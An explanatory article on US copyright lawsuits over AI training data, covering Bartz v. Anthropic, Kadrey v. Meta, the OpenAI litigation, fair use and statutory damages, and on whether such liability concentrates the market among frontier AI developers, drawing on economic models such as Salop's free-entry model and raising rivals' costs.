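# How legal liability for training data changes market concentration in frontier AI

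## Training data, legal exposure and market concentration

Companies train general-purpose AI models on very large collections of text, images, audio and computer code. Copyright protects much of that material, and most developers copied it without asking. Copyright owners in the United States have sued, and some of the suits could in principle cost a single defendant billions of dollars. The courts have not settled when developers must pay. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map from the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 US suits as of the end of August 2026. Plaintiffs filed eight more in November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

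Legal exposure over training data burdens some companies more than others. A rich company can buy licences, pay lawyers for years and survive a bad judgment, which a start-up may not manage. But people seeking damages tend to sue companies that can pay them. People therefore disagree about whether liability for training data raises market concentration among frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI at or near the highest capability then available. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Incumbents are already at the frontier, and entrants are trying to reach it. This leads to a second dispute about whether having fewer frontier developers would make advanced AI safer or more dangerous.

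### Where a claim can arise

A developer can infringe copyright when it acquires copies of works, trains on them, or releases a model that reproduces them in its output. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that three authors filed in 2024 against the developer of the Claude models, produced an unusually full public record of how the copying works. Judge William Alsup set out the facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

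In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, which are shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated books or papers). From 2024 it also spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put all the digital copies in a central library and meant to keep them forever, even those it never used for training.

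Training required further copies. Engineers selected books from the library and made a working copy of each. They removed headers and page numbers to make a cleaned copy, then converted the text into sequences of numbers called tokens, which the training process copied repeatedly. The authors argued that the finished model contained another copy in compressed form, since it could reproduce works almost verbatim, and Alsup assumed this was true in his ruling.

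Anthropic had placed filtering software between its model and the public, and the authors suing it never alleged that Claude's output, meaning whatever reaches the user, had given anyone a copy of their books. Other plaintiffs have challenged output. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of New York refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that Stein thought a summary of one author's work reproduced its plot, characters and themes. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had cited an earlier decision in which Stein found summaries of news articles too unlike the originals to infringe. The two rulings can be reconciled because copyright protects an invented plot but not the facts in a news story.

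The cost of avoiding liability differs across these stages. Filtering outputs requires software, and acquiring a work lawfully costs roughly the price of a copy. If courts come to require licences for training, a developer would have to pay a great many owners whatever price each will accept.

Developers can also face liability under laws other than copyright. A website's owner may forbid scraping in the terms of use and sue for breach of contract, as the forum Reddit did against Anthropic in 2025, though defendants often answer that federal copyright law overrides such claims. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation cover personal information in a training set no matter who owns the copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking the technical locks on protected works and provides for separate damages. Music publishers asked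 to add such a claim to their case against Anthropic, alleging that it ripped tracks from YouTube videos, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025). Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* explains that Judge Stein held in December 2025 that a developer does not break a lock by ignoring robots.txt, the file a site's owner uses to tell automated crawlers to stay away.

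### Fair use and market harm

Most of the training cases turn on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four statutory factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant took;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

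The defendant carries the burden of proving fair use. On the first factor, judges look for a transformative use, one that serves a different purpose from the original, and developers of large language models have done well on this factor. The second factor, the nature of the copied work, and the third, the amount copied, tend to matter less. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), summarises guidance that the US Copyright Office issued in May 2025. In the Office's view, using highly expressive or unpublished works counts against a developer. Copying whole works may also count against a developer, although it matters less where the purpose is transformative and little protected text reaches users.

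The main dispute is over market harm, the fourth fair use factor. The Supreme Court has called it the most important of the four because copyright exists to encourage people to write, and fewer people will write books if anyone may copy them in ways that ruin their sales.

The most direct harm is a lost sale, since people who can get a novel from a chatbot need not buy it. So far the evidence of such losses has favoured developers. Alsup's case involved no infringing output. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a parallel suit over Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Llama could not generate enough of the plaintiffs' text to matter.

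Owners also complain that they lose licence fees when developers train on their work without paying. Both judges rejected this argument. Alsup accepted that a market in training licences might develop but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *GenAI training data* notes. The owners' argument is circular because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so if the missing fee were enough, the fourth factor would favour owners every time.

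The licence-fee argument has better prospects in New York. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court there counted lost licence fees against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, because a working system for licensing such copies already existed. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, told Stein's court in October that robust markets for AI training licences also exist. The law professor Matthew Sag disputes this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that licences bought to get access to material, or to avoid or end a lawsuit, do not establish a general market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both sides can point to real deals, but they disagree about what the buyers were paying for.

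Under the theory of market dilution, a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if those works do not copy theirs. For example, a romance writer could lose readers to thousands of machine-written romances that take no text from her books. If judges accept this as harm under the fourth fair use factor, a developer could lose a case even if its filters block every output that copies a protected work.

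### What *Bartz* and *Kadrey* decided

Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, and Chhabria ruled two days later in the same federal district. Both ruled at summary judgment, where a judge decides without a trial because the evidence leaves no important facts in dispute.

Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning the purchased print books was also fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought. He found that keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and he sent that part of the case to trial.

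In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors, most of them well-known novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries and training on them. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers mostly turned out not to hold the rights. Meta won on training. But Judge Chhabria opens the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) by stating that training without permission will be illegal in most cases, and he attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor choice of arguments. They had barely mentioned market dilution and offered no evidence of it.

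The two judges disagree about dilution. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also lead to an explosion of competing works, and held that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria thought the comparison inapt because teaching produces some more writers, while a model lets one person turn out countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He expected the damage to vary with the kind of work. Lesser-known biographies would suffer, in his view, and ordinary romance and spy novels could lose much of their market, while classic works of literature would perhaps lose nothing. He thought the effect on memoirs was unclear, because people read them for who wrote them.

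Chhabria seems to have the better economic argument, since speed and volume determine whether new supply depresses sales. Proving that harm in court is harder. According to the Mass Law Blog, his opinion requires authors to show that the defendant's own model can and will produce full-length works in their genre, that those works reach the market at scale, and that readers choose them over the originals. Meta had evidence that its model had not hurt the plaintiffs' sales. Even so, Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports that Chhabria predicted plaintiffs with better records "will often win". The Copyright Office has also endorsed the dilution theory, in guidance that does not bind the courts.

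Alsup and Chhabria also disagree about pirated copies. Alsup treated building a library from them as a separate use, which later training could not excuse. Chhabria judged the download by its purpose. Because that purpose was transformative and the plaintiffs had shown no market harm, he found that the pirate source did "not move the needle", as quoted by Cleary Gottlieb.

A company entering the market would face quite different costs under these two positions. On Alsup's view, a developer can comply by buying one copy of each book, new or second-hand, and scanning it. On Chhabria's view, buying a copy offers little protection if the model dilutes the market, and the developer generally needs a licence. Chhabria added that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence, and will have to stop only if "unwilling or unable to pay". Most of the worry about concentration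 concerns developers who cannot pay. This did not much trouble Chhabria, who called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would halt a technology worth billions or trillions of dollars. He may well be right about the technology as a whole, but that does not settle which companies could continue to build it.

Neither ruling binds other judges. Chhabria's covers only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action. In October 2026 he took over three later suits against Meta by other authors, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). One claim in *Kadrey* also survived. Meta downloaded books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users upload pieces of a file to one another as they download it, and the plaintiffs say this amounted to distributing their books. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders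 Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports Meta's answer that any uploading was part and parcel of a fair use. Law professor Jorge Contreras's summary of US decisions (2026) lists one other ruling, against the legal-research company Ross Intelligence over a tool that was not generative. That case was on appeal in July 2026.

### What a loss would cost

A copyright owner who wins can claim actual losses and the infringer's resulting profits, which are hard to prove. The alternative is statutory damages, which a court sets per infringed work within a legal range, without proof of actual loss. The range runs from $750 to $30,000 for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 where the infringement was wilful. If *N* is the number of works and *a* is the award for each, the total is

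*D* = *N* × *a*, with *a* between $750 and $150,000.

The final class in *Bartz* covered about 482,000 books. Total damages would have been roughly $0.36 billion at the minimum award of $750 a book and roughly $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. A jury would have chosen an amount in that range after hearing that Anthropic knew the books were pirated. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval in July 2026. By then owners had claimed payment for about 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors objected that the sum was too small, and she replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. Others had opted out and are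 suing Anthropic separately, as Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

The same article puts the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Reaching $200 billion would take more than 1.3 million books at the maximum award, so the estimate must be based on a much larger count than the settlement's. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies. For seven million, the formula gives between $5 billion and just over $1 trillion. Why did the settlement count less than a tenth of that number?

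The law allows one award per work in a lawsuit, however many times the defendant copied it. Anthropic's pirated files included five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, but these count as one work, and further copying during training does not increase the damages.

Much of the remaining legal exposure depends on registration. Owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The class in *Bartz* accordingly included only books with a standard book number and a timely registration. Many foreign books lack a timely registration, as does nearly everything that people post online. Their owners can still sue, but they have to prove their losses.

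A further rule treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work, but courts disagree about how broadly it applies. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010) that an album qualifies for only one award of statutory damages even if the owners registered its songs separately, while courts in some other regions ask whether each part has economic value of its own. Suppose a newspaper publisher sues over 200,000 articles that appeared in issues of 100 articles each. The minimum award would be $150 million if the court counts each article as a work, but $1.5 million if it counts each issue.

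None of these rules depends on the defendant's size. A court may consider a company's means when setting an award within the range, but the minimum is the same for a start-up as for Google, and the number of works depends on how much the developer copied. A small company that trained on the same books as Anthropic would face the same range.

### The OpenAI litigation

The largest pending test is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases before Judge Stein. The news publishers alone assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Under the formula, damages for that many works would be about $8 billion at the minimum award and $1.6 trillion at the maximum, though nobody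 expects a court to award the maximum. The publishers argue that damages should be counted per article, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), but the compilation rule could greatly reduce even the $8 billion figure.

The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. The publishers say that chatbots deliver news to readers, which is what the articles were for, and that the defendants' own experts concede the models did not need news content to generalise. OpenAI answers that training was transformative and that copying in the output is rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This evidence comes from a party to the case and covers only exact copying.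 It has no bearing on dilution, and it does not settle what happens when a chatbot fetches an article from the web and paraphrases it for someone who would otherwise have clicked on it. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, thinks training was likely fair use but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and the US Justice Department has separately backed the defendants on fair use. Stein had not ruled on fair use by 5 December 2026. He need not follow either California judge, but he must follow the appeals court above him. In *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), that court stressed the classic form of market harm, in which a copy replaces the original by offering the public its protected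 expression. Cleary Gottlieb expects that decision to guide Stein. The decision is hard to reconcile with a broad theory of dilution, because works that dilute a market contain none of the original's expression.

A California ruling could come sooner. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on 21 October about Anthropic's training on song lyrics but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a later hearing.

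### Measuring concentration

Testing whether liability concentrates a market requires a measure of concentration. The crudest is the number of firms, and a better one is the combined market share of the largest few, often the top four. Economists and competition authorities also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It ranges from near zero, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index reflects differences that the simpler measures miss.

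| Market | Firms | Top-four share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: four firms with 20% each, four with 5% each | 8 | 80% | 1,700 |
| B: one firm with 65%, seven with 5% each | 8 | 80% | 4,400 |
| C: market A after its four small firms leave | 4 | 100% | 2,500 |

Markets A and B have the same number of firms and the same top-four share, but one firm dominates B. Market C shows what might happen if liability drove out the small firms in A and the survivors divided the customers equally. The index rises by 800 points from A to C. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

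Measures of concentration in frontier AI depend on what is used to calculate market share. Revenue is the usual choice, but it misses developers that give their models away. Meta released its Llama models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters for free and run them. A widely used open-weight model may have almost no share of revenue but still limit what its rivals can charge. Measured concentration also depends on which companies are counted as part of the market. Hundreds of companies adapt existing models or build products on them, and a market that includes them will look competitive even if only three firms can train frontier models.

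As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the strongest publicly available models. Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, compete with them but have somewhat weaker models. The same is true of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have released many of their models with open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all defendants in US copyright suits.

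## The case that liability favours the largest developers

Law professors, investors and, since September 2026, the US government have argued that making developers pay for training data would leave frontier AI to a few rich companies. Their argument starts from fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. A licence to train on a newspaper's archive can be a fixed cost, because the developer needs the archive whether its model has a thousand users or a billion.

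### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Economists use free-entry models to work out how many firms a market can support. Firms enter until the next one would expect to lose money. In Steven Salop's well-known 1979 version, *n* identical firms sell somewhat different products, and each customer prefers some of them to others.

Each firm serves 1/*n* of the customers. Its markup, the gap between its price and the cost of serving one more customer, is also proportional to 1/*n*, because customers have closer substitutes when there are more firms. Multiplying the two gives each firm a yearly profit, before fixed costs, of *S*/*n*². Here *S* is a sum of money that grows with the number of customers and with how much they care about the differences between products. If each firm also pays a fixed cost of *F* a year, entry stops when the profit only just covers it:

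*S*/*n*² = *F*, so *n* = √(*S*/*F*).

The number of firms is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost, so quadrupling the cost halves the number of firms. If *S* is $200 billion and the fixed cost is $2 billion, the market supports ten equal firms and has a Herfindahl index of 1,000. If the fixed cost rises to $8 billion, the market supports five equal firms and the index rises to 2,000, a level US agencies would call highly concentrated.

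*F* includes the cost of chips, engineers and electricity as well as data, so the effect of a licence bill depends on how large the other costs are. If the other fixed costs are $2 billion, an extra $500 million a year for licences reduces the number of firms from ten to about nine. If they are $8 billion, the same bill reduces the number of firms by only 3%.

A fee proportional to revenue reduces entry much less. If every firm pays a share *r* of its revenue, firms pass part of the fee on to customers through higher prices. In Salop's model, each firm's profit before fixed costs then falls only to (1 − *r*)*S*/*n*², and the number of firms becomes √((1 − *r*)*S*/*F*). A fee of 2.5% lowers the number of firms from 10 to about 9.9.

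The model assumes identical firms, but the contrast is greater when they differ in size. A hypothetical licence bill of $500 million a year would be 2.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but five times the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. If copyright owners charged 2.5% of revenue instead, the large company would still pay $500 million and the small one would pay $2.5 million.

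Copyright owners would probably charge a small developer less than a large one, because a publisher that asks for more than the developer can afford will get nothing. The argument that fixed costs favour large developers is therefore weaker for licence fees than for the work of obtaining licences, which costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

### Finding and paying the owners

Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, describe that work in detail. Carrier is a law professor at Rutgers, and Slater is a policy consultant who used to work for Google. They point out that no official register lists copyrighted works and their owners. People who comment on Reddit or under a local newspaper's stories own the rights to what they write. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and few of their owners actively manage the rights. Even for a book in print, whether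 the author or the publisher can license training may depend on a contract written without AI in mind.

Carrier and Slater conclude that only large companies could absorb such costs. Meta's experience before *Kadrey* is better evidence that licensing is difficult than that large companies can manage it more easily. If even Meta could not license books because publishers mostly did not hold the rights, a licence requirement obstructs everyone, and large companies must get their advantage from something else, such as the user data their platforms already hold or the money to fight in court.

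Carrier and Slater also expect most licence fees to go to owners of large catalogues, such as Universal Music Group, which owns publishing rights to over five million songs, and the picture agency Getty, which claims 625 million items. They think these owners might refuse to license a product that threatened their own business. They cite the law professor Xiyin Tang, who foresees a market in which a few large sellers deal with a few large buyers. Individual artists would gain little. Stability AI, which commercialised the image generator Stable Diffusion, was worth roughly $1 billion when the model became famous. The model had been trained on more than two billion images, so giving the artists the whole company would have amounted to a one-off payment of about 50 cents an image.

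The cost of replacing pirated books is a less convincing reason to think liability favours the largest developers. The argument is that if the law bars developers from using shadow libraries, each will have to scan millions of books for itself, and only the largest technology companies could match Google, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million. But Google spent less than $25 a book, and Anthropic built its own scanned collection for many millions of dollars. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model could afford that too. University researchers and small start-ups would have more difficulty.

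Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, argued in November 2025 that developers need specialised staff to negotiate large content agreements, audit them and fit the material into their systems, and that small companies cannot afford such teams. He added that the expense recurs because data goes out of date. In a field experiment he ran with colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit, measured in clicks, after a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked. A language model's knowledge of grammar or history goes out of date far more slowly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a frontier developer must renew its licences. It is more relevant to chatbots that answer questions about the news.

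Peukert expects concentration to reinforce itself, because a developer with better data attracts more users, whose behaviour provides more data, while rivals fall back on older and narrower material. He also expects small publishers and independent writers to leave the market because they cannot negotiate directly with AI companies.

Carrier and Slater conclude that courts should protect fair use. Peukert instead wants developers to pay through a statutory licence, which would let them use works without individual permission for a fee set by law or a public body. Larger developers would contribute more of the total. In terms of Salop's model, this would replace a fixed cost with something closer to a share of revenue. Peukert's argument therefore counts against privately negotiated licences but is compatible with a general duty to pay.

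Peukert and Slater have ties to organisations with a stake in the dispute. Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub have supported Peukert's research with money or data, and he belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, German societies that collect royalties for copyright owners. Slater worked for years at Google, which is a defendant in lawsuits over AI training.

A developer that trains without licences may instead have to pay for a legal defence, which is also largely a fixed cost. The standard example is the start-up Ross Intelligence. The media company Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 for training a legal search engine on memos that incorporated its summaries of court decisions, according to Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025). Ross shut down in 2021 while fighting the expensive lawsuit. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia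 ruled against it on 29 September 2026, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had been closed for about five years by then, so even a victory would have come too late to save it. But Ross was building a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters' own research service, Westlaw. Most copyright owners have no such reason to pursue a small developer, and small firms are rarely sued.

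### The Justice Department and the outside briefs

The US Department of Justice made the competition argument in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in Judge Stein's court on 1 September 2026. It warned that an erroneous ruling on fair use would hamper competition in language models, because "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary to pay licensing fees". A few firms would then control training. The Department added that most of the fees would go to old media companies, which have published the most text, and that independent publishers would lose tools that help them compete.

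The Department devoted one paragraph of a 20-page filing to this argument. It gave no figures for what licences would cost or how many developers could afford them. In a footnote, it took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible, given the number of works and the difficulty of coordinating their owners. It also noted there that publishers can sell developers special access to paywalled or real-time material whether or not training is fair use. Even if OpenAI won completely, some data would therefore still be for sale, and richer developers could buy more of it.

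The administration has its own interests, since its stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI. It told Stein that a licensing requirement would put US companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyrights. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, asked President Trump in October 2025 to have the Department oppose large class actions and heavily compounded statutory damages. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the administration's filing is advisory and has no legal force.

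Start-up advocates and investors have backed OpenAI as well. Rijo lists a joint brief by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, and the Developers Alliance, along with one from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Their support matters because, on this argument, a licensing requirement would keep start-ups out. Khosla Ventures, however, was an early investor in OpenAI, so it stands to gain from an incumbent's success as well as from a market open to new companies. Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, also filed in support of OpenAI.

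Other start-ups disagree. Some AI companies have sided with the authors and publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A company that has already paid for its data, or that sells licensed data to others, would benefit if the law required its competitors to pay too. Anti-monopoly campaigners are also divided. Hendrix places the Open Markets Institute, which opposes concentrated corporate power, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the plaintiffs' side, while OpenAI's list of supporting briefs includes one by Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management. Of the 52 briefs that reached the court by the 30 October deadline, 26 supported the plaintiffs and 18 the defendants, according to Albanese's *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (2026).

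Liability could favour the largest developers even though they spend heavily to defeat it, because a rule can hurt a company and hurt its rivals more. OpenAI would presumably prefer to owe nothing, even if free training data also helped entrants. Its opposition suggests that it expects liability to cost more than any protection from competition would be worth, but does not show how the same rule would affect smaller companies.

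### Raising rivals' costs

A company can sometimes profit by accepting a cost that falls more heavily on its competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and Salop and the law professor Thomas Krattenmaker applied the idea to antitrust law in 1986.

In the free-entry model, a new legal duty raises an incumbent's profit only if the incumbent's fixed cost ends up lower than an entrant's. Suppose again that ten firms each have a fixed cost of $2 billion and just break even. A new duty then raises an entrant's fixed cost to $8 billion, and the market shrinks to five firms, each earning $8 billion before fixed costs. An incumbent whose fixed cost rose only to $4 billion would make a profit of $4 billion a year, while one whose fixed cost rose to $8 billion would still just break even.

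Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), law professors at Stanford and Cardozo, apply this reasoning to training data in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*. They ask why AI companies pay for material they insist they may use for free. OpenAI, for example, defends training on public data as fair use in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which also lists partnerships with over 20 publications, including The Atlantic and News Corp titles. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Stein that the law does not recognise lost licence fees as harm. Yet every payment for training rights helps the plaintiffs argue that a market for those rights exists.

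Lemley and Noti-Victor's term for this is anticompetitive acquiescence: giving up a legal right one might have won, with the effect of burdening rivals. It works in stages:

1. A large developer buys a training licence from an owner who has not sued it.
2. The deal becomes evidence that owners can sell such licences, and other deals add to that evidence.
3. A court counts the missing fee as market harm, which weakens the fair use defence of every developer, including the one that signed.
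4. Later entrants must buy licences before they train or face a greater risk of losing in court. The incumbent trained its early models without paying and now has the revenue to cover the fees.

Lemley and Noti-Victor give an example from music streaming. For almost a decade, streaming services did not object to paying one type of royalty that they arguably did not owe. Congress then made the payment mandatory in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, without much controversy and before any court had decided whether the services owed it.

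It is less clear that AI incumbents will pay less than entrants. Lemley and Noti-Victor think they will, because copyright owners keen to settle may accept a low price for past use and incumbents can keep running their existing models. In the *Bartz* settlement, however, Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each pirated book, whereas under Judge Alsup's ruling an entrant can buy a second-hand copy and scan it. OpenAI faces claims over millions of works it has already copied, and a new company would face no such claims. Incumbents have an advantage in future licensing only if owners charge entrants as much or more, or if incumbents can spread the same fee over many more customers.

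In a shorter article on the theory, Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that it is hard to attribute anticompetitive intent to the deals, even where they have anticompetitive effects, because companies often settle simply to end uncertainty. Sag argues that developers may also be paying for access to paywalled archives, for a steady supply of new articles or to avoid a lawsuit. A company facing potentially ruinous damages would be taking a great risk if it weakened its own defence mainly to hinder future competitors. Any effect on entrants is more plausibly unintended than planned, though it would burden them just as much.

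Lemley's clients have a stake in the theory. He represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases over AI training and formerly represented Meta. He and Noti-Victor recommend that judges who find training highly transformative give little weight to licensing deals, an approach that would help those clients. Noti-Victor reports no conflict of interest.

### The circularity objection

The theory requires a court to count licensing deals as evidence of harm. Many scholars, including Lemley, object that this is circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to it. Counting the deals would also let private companies determine the law for everyone else.

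Developers that buy licences out of caution can weaken the fair use defence for others. Suppose a publisher offers a developer a licence for $5 million, and the developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a fair use case that would cost $10 million to defend. It may well buy the licence to avoid the legal costs. If a judge later treats that payment as proof of a licensing market, the next developer's chance of winning falls, and it has even more reason to buy. In 2007 the law professor James Gibson described this process as the accretion of rights. Lemley and Noti-Victor warn that fair use would eventually protect only the uses that are too troublesome to license.

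The usual reply is that courts need not count every imaginable licence fee as harm. In *Texaco*, the federal appeals court in New York limited the harm to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. That limit excludes fanciful claims but makes actual licensing deals more important, because they are the natural evidence that a market is reasonable. The court has also held that copyright owners cannot block a transformative use merely by starting to sell licences for it, and in 2015 it found Google's book scanning fair despite arguments about a possible licensing market. In *Texaco*, by contrast, scientists had photocopied articles to read them, which is the use the publishers sold them for. Much therefore depends on whether Stein regards training as closer to reading an article or to indexing a library.

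Lemley and Noti-Victor attribute the developers' two California victories partly to the absence of a licensing market when the first suits began. The rulings do not fit that explanation well, since Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as a harm. On the judges' reasoning, even many new licensing deals would not weaken a developer's defence. The risk of acquiescence is greater in New York, where Judge Stein has to apply *Texaco*.

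### Indemnities and insurance

Legal exposure can also influence which developer a customer chooses, because a business may worry that a copyright owner will sue it over a model's output. Between September and November 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each announced indemnities for business customers, promising to pay their legal costs and damages in such a case. To qualify, a customer typically has to leave the supplier's filters switched on and must not set out to infringe.

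An indemnity is worth no more than the supplier can pay. If a start-up with $50 million in assets promises to cover a loss of $1 billion, the customer can count on at most $50 million. A bank or a film studio might therefore choose a large supplier even if the start-up's model is just as good. Open-weight models have a further disadvantage, because people who download one usually get no indemnity from its developer, although a cloud company that hosts the model may offer its own.

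Insurance could reduce the gap between large and small developers. For example, a developer with $100 million in revenue might face a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion judgment, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. It could afford a $15 million annual premium, but an uninsured judgment would bankrupt it.

Insurers have good reasons to refuse to cover this liability. They make money by collecting premiums from many customers whose losses come at different times, but a single appellate ruling against fair use could expose every developer to claims at once. Insurers also generally avoid paying for deliberate wrongdoing, and downloading books from a known pirate site can look deliberate. Standard US general liability policies already exclude most copyright claims that do not arise from advertising. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced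 optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying for specialised policies.

A company with tens of billions of dollars can bear the risk itself, while a start-up without insurance has to find investors who will accept it. The effect on customers is probably smaller for now, because copyright owners have mostly sued developers rather than the businesses that use their models. If owners started suing those businesses, a supplier's ability to honour its indemnity would matter much more.

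## The case that lawsuits fall on those who can pay

A start-up with little money is hard to insure, but it is also hardly worth suing. Shishene Jing, who investigated the AI industry for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this point in July 2026 in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. She was replying to Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory of anticompetitive acquiescence, in which large developers' licensing deals lead courts to require licences from everyone. Jing objects that a stricter precedent hurts a small company only if a copyright owner sues it, wins and collects the money.

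### When a lawsuit pays

Suppose an owner has a probability *p* of winning damages of *D* from a defendant with assets of *A*, and the lawsuit costs *c*. The owner cannot collect more than the defendant has, so an owner who cares only about money will sue when

*p* × min(*D*, *A*) > *c*,

where min(*D*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. The table shows the result for a lawsuit that costs $10 million and has an even chance of winning $1 billion.

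| Defendant's assets | Expected recovery | Expected gain from suing | What the defendant loses if the owner wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2.5 million | −$7.5 million | everything |
| $500 million | $250 million | $240 million | everything |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $490 million | a fifth of its assets |

At these odds and costs, suing pays against any company with more than $20 million.

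Jing argues that suing a four-person start-up costs about the same as suing a $100 billion company, because the owner has to question engineers and hire machine-learning experts either way. But most small AI companies spend their investors' money on computing as fast as they raise it, and a large judgment would put them out of business. Jing adds that a newspaper can present itself as the underdog when it sues OpenAI, but would look like a bully if it sued a handful of engineers.

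Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay what a court might award. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School analysed the problem in 1986. A company with $5 million cannot lose more than that, however much harm it does, so it has too little reason to be careful or buy insurance. It might download a pirated library that a richer company would avoid. Jing cites Shavell's related finding that people sometimes don't sue even when a lawsuit would benefit society, because they weigh their own costs against their own winnings. Shavell also showed that they can sue too often, because they ignore the costs they impose on others.

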